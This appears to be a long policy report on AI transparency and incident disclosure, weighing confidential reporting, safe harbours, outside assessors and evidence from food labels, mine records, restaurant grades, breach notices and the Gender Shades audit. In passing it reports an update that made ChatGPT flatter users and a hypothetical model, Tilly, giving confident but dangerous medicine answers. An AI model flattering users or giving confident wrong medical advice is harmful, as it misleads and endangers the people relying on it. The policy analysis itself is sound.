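Yearly summaries may be nearly useless when the legal threshold is so high. Suppose California receives two reports in 2027, and the summary lists two critical safety incidents, one involving loss of control. Readers couldn't tell which company was responsible or whether it had fixed the problem. If the state added enough detail to make the summary useful, readers might well guess the company, because only a few develop such models.

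NHTSA's crash files show that a regulator can publish individual reports with the company's name and still receive them, because the law requires companies to report. But even when reports are public, a regulator still needs to be able to check them against other evidence, as Cruise's omission showed.

### How confidential reporting works in aviation

The usual model for confidential reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people who work in aviation report hazards, including their own mistakes. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use a report to punish anyone.

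NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, it has uncovered information that no other source contained. Pilots trust NASA partly because it has no power over them. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system. An agency that doesn't regulate an industry may also be more eager to receive reports of problems, because a regulator can worry that a large number of them will make it look incompetent.

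The argument for confidentiality is strongest for near misses, since there is no victim who needs the report to claim compensation. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, so a rule that kept only harmless incidents confidential would still cover most reports. Safety researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished.

Other industries have struggled to copy aviation's success. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

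AI developers may be more like railways than airlines. They compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Harms from general-purpose models also occur in many industries, so no single group of professionals sees most of them.

NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but removing OpenAI's name from an account of the Hugging Face breach would hardly conceal who was involved. Anonymity would protect individual employees better. An engineer at Northmere who had watched colleagues ignore a dangerous answer might report it to a body that promised not to reveal her name. NIST, one of the three US agencies that accept voluntary reports about AI agents, could perhaps take on NASA's role, since it doesn't regulate developers.

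### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from a particular legal consequence if they meet certain conditions. The FAA's promise not to use ASRS reports for punishment is one example. A safe harbour for AI could protect developers from fines over incidents they report promptly, or stop courts from using the reports as evidence.

Some evidence suggests that such protection encourages reporting. In a survey cited by *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report. However, the survey measured only what doctors said they would do, and large companies may not respond to the threat of a lawsuit as doctors do. The same paper notes that companies expecting litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with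 less information than a confidential report would give them.

A safe harbour would disadvantage people like the woman who took Tilly's advice. If it covered Northmere's report, she would lose a clear statement of what went wrong. If it also covered the log of her conversation and the instructions to raters, she might lose her case. A narrower rule could protect only the report and leave the underlying records available to a court. Northmere should also lose the protection if its report is late or leaves out something important.

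A regulator can't easily use one system both to encourage candour and to punish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that systems with both goals are rare, because learning and accountability usually require opposite design choices. With two systems, companies would have to report serious harm to a regulator that can penalise them, while their staff could report near misses to a separate body without that power.

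### What secret reports leave out

If only the regulator reads a report, nobody else can tell whether the regulator acted on it. The AI Office might receive Northmere's report on Tilly, misjudge it and file it away. The insurer whose chatbot runs on the same model would have no warning, and neither would its customers.

The regulator also wouldn't hear about every case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had trouble with a product. 81% had told the retailer or service provider and 26% the manufacturer, but only 10% had told a government agency. A customer harmed by Tilly would probably complain to the pharmacy chain. If other people could read about the first case, some might recognise their own experience and report it.

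Secrecy can also keep the public from learning about a fault for years. Manufacturers of other products have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects out of public view. A law that made every AI incident report confidential could have a similar effect, even when the company had not sought secrecy.

Other developers and deployers can receive warnings without full publication. Cybersecurity companies already exchange information through sector-wide centres. In nuclear power, countries collect reports nationally and send those with lessons for others to an international system. An AI version would need clear rules on competition law, because rivals who meet to discuss safety might also discuss prices or release dates. It would also have to include small companies that build on a model, or they could miss the warnings.

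On balance, the case for publication is strongest when somebody has been seriously hurt. A regulator could name the product and its developer and describe the harm and the remedy, while withholding the victim's identity and any details that would help an attacker. Near misses are better suited to confidential reporting, as long as somebody publishes the patterns in those reports and warns other companies that use the affected model.

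### Outside assessors and redaction

Assessors can examine material too sensitive to publish and tell the public their conclusions. They could read Northmere's filtering code, search its training data or replay Tilly's conversation on older copies of the model. There is demand for this kind of review. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, policymakers rated independent audits significantly higher than the other groups did. But 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether audits were available for the AI tool they used.

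Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. xAI raised the same worry about rivals in court, but Anthropic added a safety argument, that faster competitors could also leave less time to make AI safe. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic would also benefit commercially from keeping the evidence secret.

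The assessment still gave the public METR's separate conclusion, missing from Anthropic's own account, that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider with no access could hardly have known this, and a regulator reading in private might never have made it public.

METR's work was about the pace of research, but a similar arrangement could work for disclosures about training data or an incident. Its value would depend largely on who controls the redactions. If Northmere could remove any passage it liked from a report on Tilly, readers might learn that the model was faulty but not that Northmere had known for months. A regulator or judge with access to the full text could decide which passages really contained secrets. The assessor could also state publicly whether the redacted evidence would change a reader's view of the company.

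## Does disclosure change what companies do?

Publishing information or showing it to an assessor does little for the public unless the company then behaves differently. That change is the last step in the cycle Fung and colleagues described, and it is hard to attribute to disclosure because companies change for many reasons at once. A food maker might drop an ingredient because of a new label, a lawsuit or a cheaper substitute.

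To separate a disclosure rule's effect from other changes, researchers usually compare companies the rule affected with similar companies it didn't. Suppose accidents fall by 20% at companies that must publish their safety records and by 8% at those that needn't. Researchers can then attribute only the 12-percentage-point difference to the rule, and only if accidents would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

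Much of the evidence comes from food labels, mine safety records, restaurant grades and data breach notices. Food labels resemble development disclosure because they list what is in a product. The other three are closer to incident disclosure, although mine safety records and restaurant grades also reflect inspectors' judgments of how a business is run.

### Food labels

*How food labeling has affected consumer and industry behavior* summarises a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 60 studies of food labelling from 11 countries. Labelling reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%, and increased their vegetable intake by 13.5%. It had no significant effect on their intake of saturated fat, fruit or whole grains.

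Manufacturers changed some ingredients much more than others. After labelling, packaged foods contained 64.3% less trans fat and 8.9% less sodium, but calories, saturated fat and fibre did not change significantly. Trans fat was probably an easy case because manufacturers can often replace it with another fat without noticeably changing the taste, and a zero on the packet appeals to shoppers. Doctors and some governments were also campaigning against trans fat, so labelling may not have caused the whole fall.

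FoodNavigator-USA's *Study* (2019) adds that neither the type of label nor whether labelling was voluntary or mandatory made a consistent difference. This finding doesn't justify accepting just any training data summary, because even a crude food label gives shoppers definite information about one product, while OpenAI's California document covers all the company's systems together.

The trans fat figure also measures an ingredient, not the heart disease it causes. The AI equivalent would be a fall in the amount of pirated or private material in training data. That might be enough for an author worried about copyright, but it would be only a first step for Tilly's customers, because Northmere could drop an embarrassing health forum from its data and keep rewarding confident answers.

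Food labels were often wrong. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

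Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. Federal law doesn't let shoppers sue over a false label, and though they can try suing under state law, that is expensive. Competitors can sue, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola pomegranate drink. At the time, a federal agency was investigating POM's own health claims.

Labelling can even make a product worse. After the United States made sesame a labelled allergen, some food makers added sesame to products and declared it, because declaring an allergen is much less risky than missing a trace of one. Labels became more accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer things to eat. AI developers have a similar incentive. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material is safe whatever the datasets contain, and making such a statement gives a developer no reason to remove the material.

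### Mine safety records

In April 2010, the Upper Big Branch mine disaster killed 29 miners in West Virginia. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law. It required mine owners registered with the SEC to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner had to announce it within four business days.

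This information was already public. The federal mine safety agency had posted its inspection results online since 2000, typically within a day, but few people visited the site. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore test what happens when the same facts reach a new audience. It compared mines owned by the 151 companies covered by the law with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC, before and after the change.

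Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. The comparison looks sound because the two groups had followed similar trends for the previous ten years and had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that applied to all mines. Inspectors could have made the figures look better by downgrading serious violations to minor ones that owners didn't have to report, but the number of minor citations didn't rise.

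Investors seem to have been part of the reason. A company's shares fell by about 0.4% on average after it announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger than when a citation appeared only on the agency's website. Greater safety also reduced coal mines' output per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

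This is strong evidence that disclosing outcomes can make people safer, but mine owners only had to repeat what government inspectors had found. Inspectors visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, and they write the citations. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own incident report and decides which risks matter enough to investors to include in its financial filings. The study of securities filings found that companies reported the incident itself there in fewer than 2% of cases.

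### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for many years before it made them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and in January 1998 inspectors began issuing a grade card for each restaurant's window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found three effects:

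- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Customers began to care about the scores. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The hospital figure matters most, because the scores could have risen if inspectors had just become more generous. Jin and Leslie estimated it by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders. Their result was very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and Fung, Graham and Weil used Los Angeles as their model case.

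Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the hospital result doesn't hold up. They reproduced it from the same source, then added many more years of data and the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the mid-1990s, mainly because of contamination at a single egg ranch, and it was dying down just as the grade cards appeared. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Southern California with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the cards.

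Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which they applied the original method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the test showed an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. In Orange County, which has not graded its restaurants in modern times, the rate of salmonella illness fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

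In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the fall relative to the rest of California but acknowledge that it is statistically insignificant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which could have happened if, for instance, restaurant chains raised their standards everywhere. But it would be odd for the cards to help Orange County more than Los Angeles, and salmonella had been declining in both places since before 1998.

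Nobody has shown that the cards had no effect on health, either. Foodborne hospital admissions are rare and clustered, and Ho and colleagues concede that their improved methods couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect. They didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence still suggests that restaurants got better scores and diners paid attention, but not that fewer people fell ill.

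A later study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, supports the claim about diners. When the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced intentions to buy by another 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second.

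### Notices of data breaches

By the end of 2009, 45 American states required companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost. Of these rules, breach laws most resemble AI incident disclosure, because a company has to report its own failure. The states passed their laws in different years, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, they used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, and allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

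In a prepublication version of their paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated that state data breach notification laws cut identity theft from breaches by an average of 5.7%. In an earlier draft, with data only up to 2007, they had estimated 2%, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The effect seems to be small, and its size depends on the years studied.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from companies. Identity theft could fall because companies protected data better, or because people who got a notice froze their credit. Counting breaches wouldn't show whether companies improved, since the number of known breaches rises as soon as companies have to report them. AI incident laws will have the same problem. If New York's office receives more reports in 2028 than in 2027, models could have become more dangerous, or developers could have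 become more honest about reporting incidents.

Breach disclosure laws are supposed to work mainly by making companies fear for their reputation, but the evidence for this is mixed. Romanosky and colleagues cite one study in which a company's shares fell by 0.6% on the day it disclosed a breach and soon recovered. In another, companies that had suffered a breach performed worse overall the following year than companies that hadn't, but their sales grew more. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says that whether the laws work is "far from settled".

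Part of the difficulty may be that breach notification laws vary so much. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research that groups them by whether regulators also receive the notice, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone.

Breach notices have the advantage of going to the people at risk, whereas the AI incident laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to report to officials. If Northmere discovered that its model often missed interactions with blood thinners, a message to everyone who had asked it about these drugs could prevent injuries immediately, even if improving the model took months.

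### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known AI example is Gender Shades, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017, researchers tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (which makes Face++) and found that they were far more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the results in December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

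All three companies released new versions within about six months of hearing the results. In August 2018, researchers repeated the test and added two companies. For each program, they measured the gap in error rates between the group it handled worst and the group it handled best.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
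| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

Allmendinger and colleagues cite this follow-up and the mine study as evidence that disclosure can push companies to reduce risks. Publicity is the most likely explanation for the improvement, especially since the largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. But Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start.

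The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US government tested 189 face recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

The published error rates seem to have changed how at least some of the companies trained their models. Microsoft and IBM both emphasised the importance of training data when they announced their new versions. IBM then built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed to help train face recognition. This created a new privacy problem that an error rate wouldn't reveal.

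Gender Shades is early evidence about the effects of publishing test results, which is neither development disclosure nor incident disclosure. The researchers chose the test, ran it and named the companies, so no company had to admit anything.

### Evidence from AI developers since 2025

The new AI laws are too recent for a study like the one on mines. The EU has been able to enforce its rule on training data summaries only since August 2026, and New York's incident law has not yet taken effect. Shen and colleagues called the first California documents too vague to change how companies train their models, but they assessed only the documents and did not measure what the companies did.

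Incidents rarely change even the risk warnings that companies publish. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 1% of the incidents they studied led the company to revise its warning in a way that referred to the incident. The companies may still have acted on the other incidents, since Google, for example, can repair Gemini without changing its annual report.

Individual cases are more encouraging. After the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and xAI began publishing its system prompts after Grok's posts about South Africa. In both cases, however, users had seen the fault before the company explained it. The cases suggest that companies act quickly when a failure is already public and embarrassing, but they are poor evidence that a confidential report to an official would have the same effect.

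The effect of the new laws will be hard to measure. The EU rule applies to every general-purpose model on its market, so few comparable developers fall outside it. Researchers would also need to know what was in the training data before and after the rule, which companies don't disclose. Incident laws may be a little easier to study if somebody measures harm independently, as hospitals did for foodborne illness. Otherwise the reports themselves will be the only record of harm.

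### Why some disclosures work better than others

The successes and failures differ mainly in whether the information allows comparison, whether its users have an alternative, whether anybody checks it, and whether bad results have consequences for the company.

| Disclosure | Comparable measure | User's alternative | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food labels | Amount per serving | Another product | Very few official checks | Rare |
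| Mine safety records | Citations | Another investment | Federal inspectors | Fines, closures, a lower share price |
| Restaurant grades | A letter | Another restaurant | County inspectors | Lost customers |
| Breach notices | None | A credit freeze, sometimes another company | Mostly the company itself | Varies by state |
| Gender Shades | Error rate by group | Another supplier | Outside researchers | Bad publicity |

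Five cases are too few to prove which of these four conditions matter most. Food makers removed trans fat even though hardly anybody checked their labels, so disclosure can evidently work even when not all four are met.

#### A comparable measure

Training data summaries are harder to compare than restaurants' letter grades. If two developers both report "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens", readers can't tell whose dataset is larger. Developers' disclosures in California also lack a common format. Shen and colleagues point out that the state's earlier privacy disclosures had the same problem, and that critics called them "functionally useless".

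Incident counts are hard to compare across companies because a company that searches for harm finds more of it, as Northmere and Calder showed. Of the measures used in the older cases, error rates on a shared test carry over best. A regulator could ask every model the same 500 questions about medicines, much as Gender Shades tested each system on the same photographs.

#### A user with an alternative

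Romanosky and colleagues cite a study which found that the fattiest salad dressings lost the most market share in a chain of New York grocery stores when nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States. Shoppers could respond to the labels simply by buying a different dressing.

Someone who objects to how developers collect data has far less choice. Shen and colleagues note that companies often train on as much of the internet as they can, so every model that writes news well may have been trained on copyrighted articles. If so, even perfectly clear summaries would give customers no reason to switch.

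Disclosing harm meets this condition better. If disclosure shows that Calder's model gives safer answers about medicines than Northmere's, the pharmacy chain can change supplier. The woman who asked about her painkiller can't easily do that, because she probably doesn't know whose model Tilly runs on. But whoever uses the disclosure to put pressure on a company doesn't have to be the person at risk, as with mines, where investors reacted and miners benefited.

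#### A checker

Outside inspectors aren't always reliable. The Transparency Policy Project mentions research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scores among inspectors in New York. But companies' own figures can be much further off. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the Gender Shades test, while the auditors measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence.

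Claims about training data will be harder to check than claims about food. An FDA laboratory can measure the vitamin A in a carton of juice, but nobody can list everything a model was trained on by examining the finished model. Shen and colleagues add that food regulators couldn't keep up even with many scientists on staff, and that government agencies have few AI experts, if any. An outsider can check an incident report more easily by replaying the conversation, but only while the model is still available.

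#### A penalty

Under breach laws, the maximum civil penalty for the same failure was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas but $500,000 in Florida. A fall in share price can also act as a penalty. American companies must report their toxic emissions, and Romanosky and colleagues cite research finding that those whose shares fell most after the first reports later cut their emissions the most.

The EU's fines for AI developers are large enough to matter, but California's likely penalties are not, at least for the biggest companies. The sesame case shows that what a law punishes matters too. If regulators fine developers for leaving something out but never for being vague, developers will still be safest writing "may include".

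#### The cost of fixing the problem

Companies also respond more readily when they can fix the problem easily. Food makers could switch to other fats. IBM released a better face analysis program in about two months, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs in about six. Mine owners accepted a cost of nearly 1% of revenue, but they might have responded differently to a much larger one.

For AI, how hard it is to make a change depends heavily on when the disclosure comes. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, and the pharmacy chain can change Tilly's instructions in minutes. A training data summary is due only when the model is released, after the developer has paid for the training. Properly removing a source would then usually mean training the model again, so even a developer embarrassed by its summary is more likely to change the data for its next model than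 to fix the current one.
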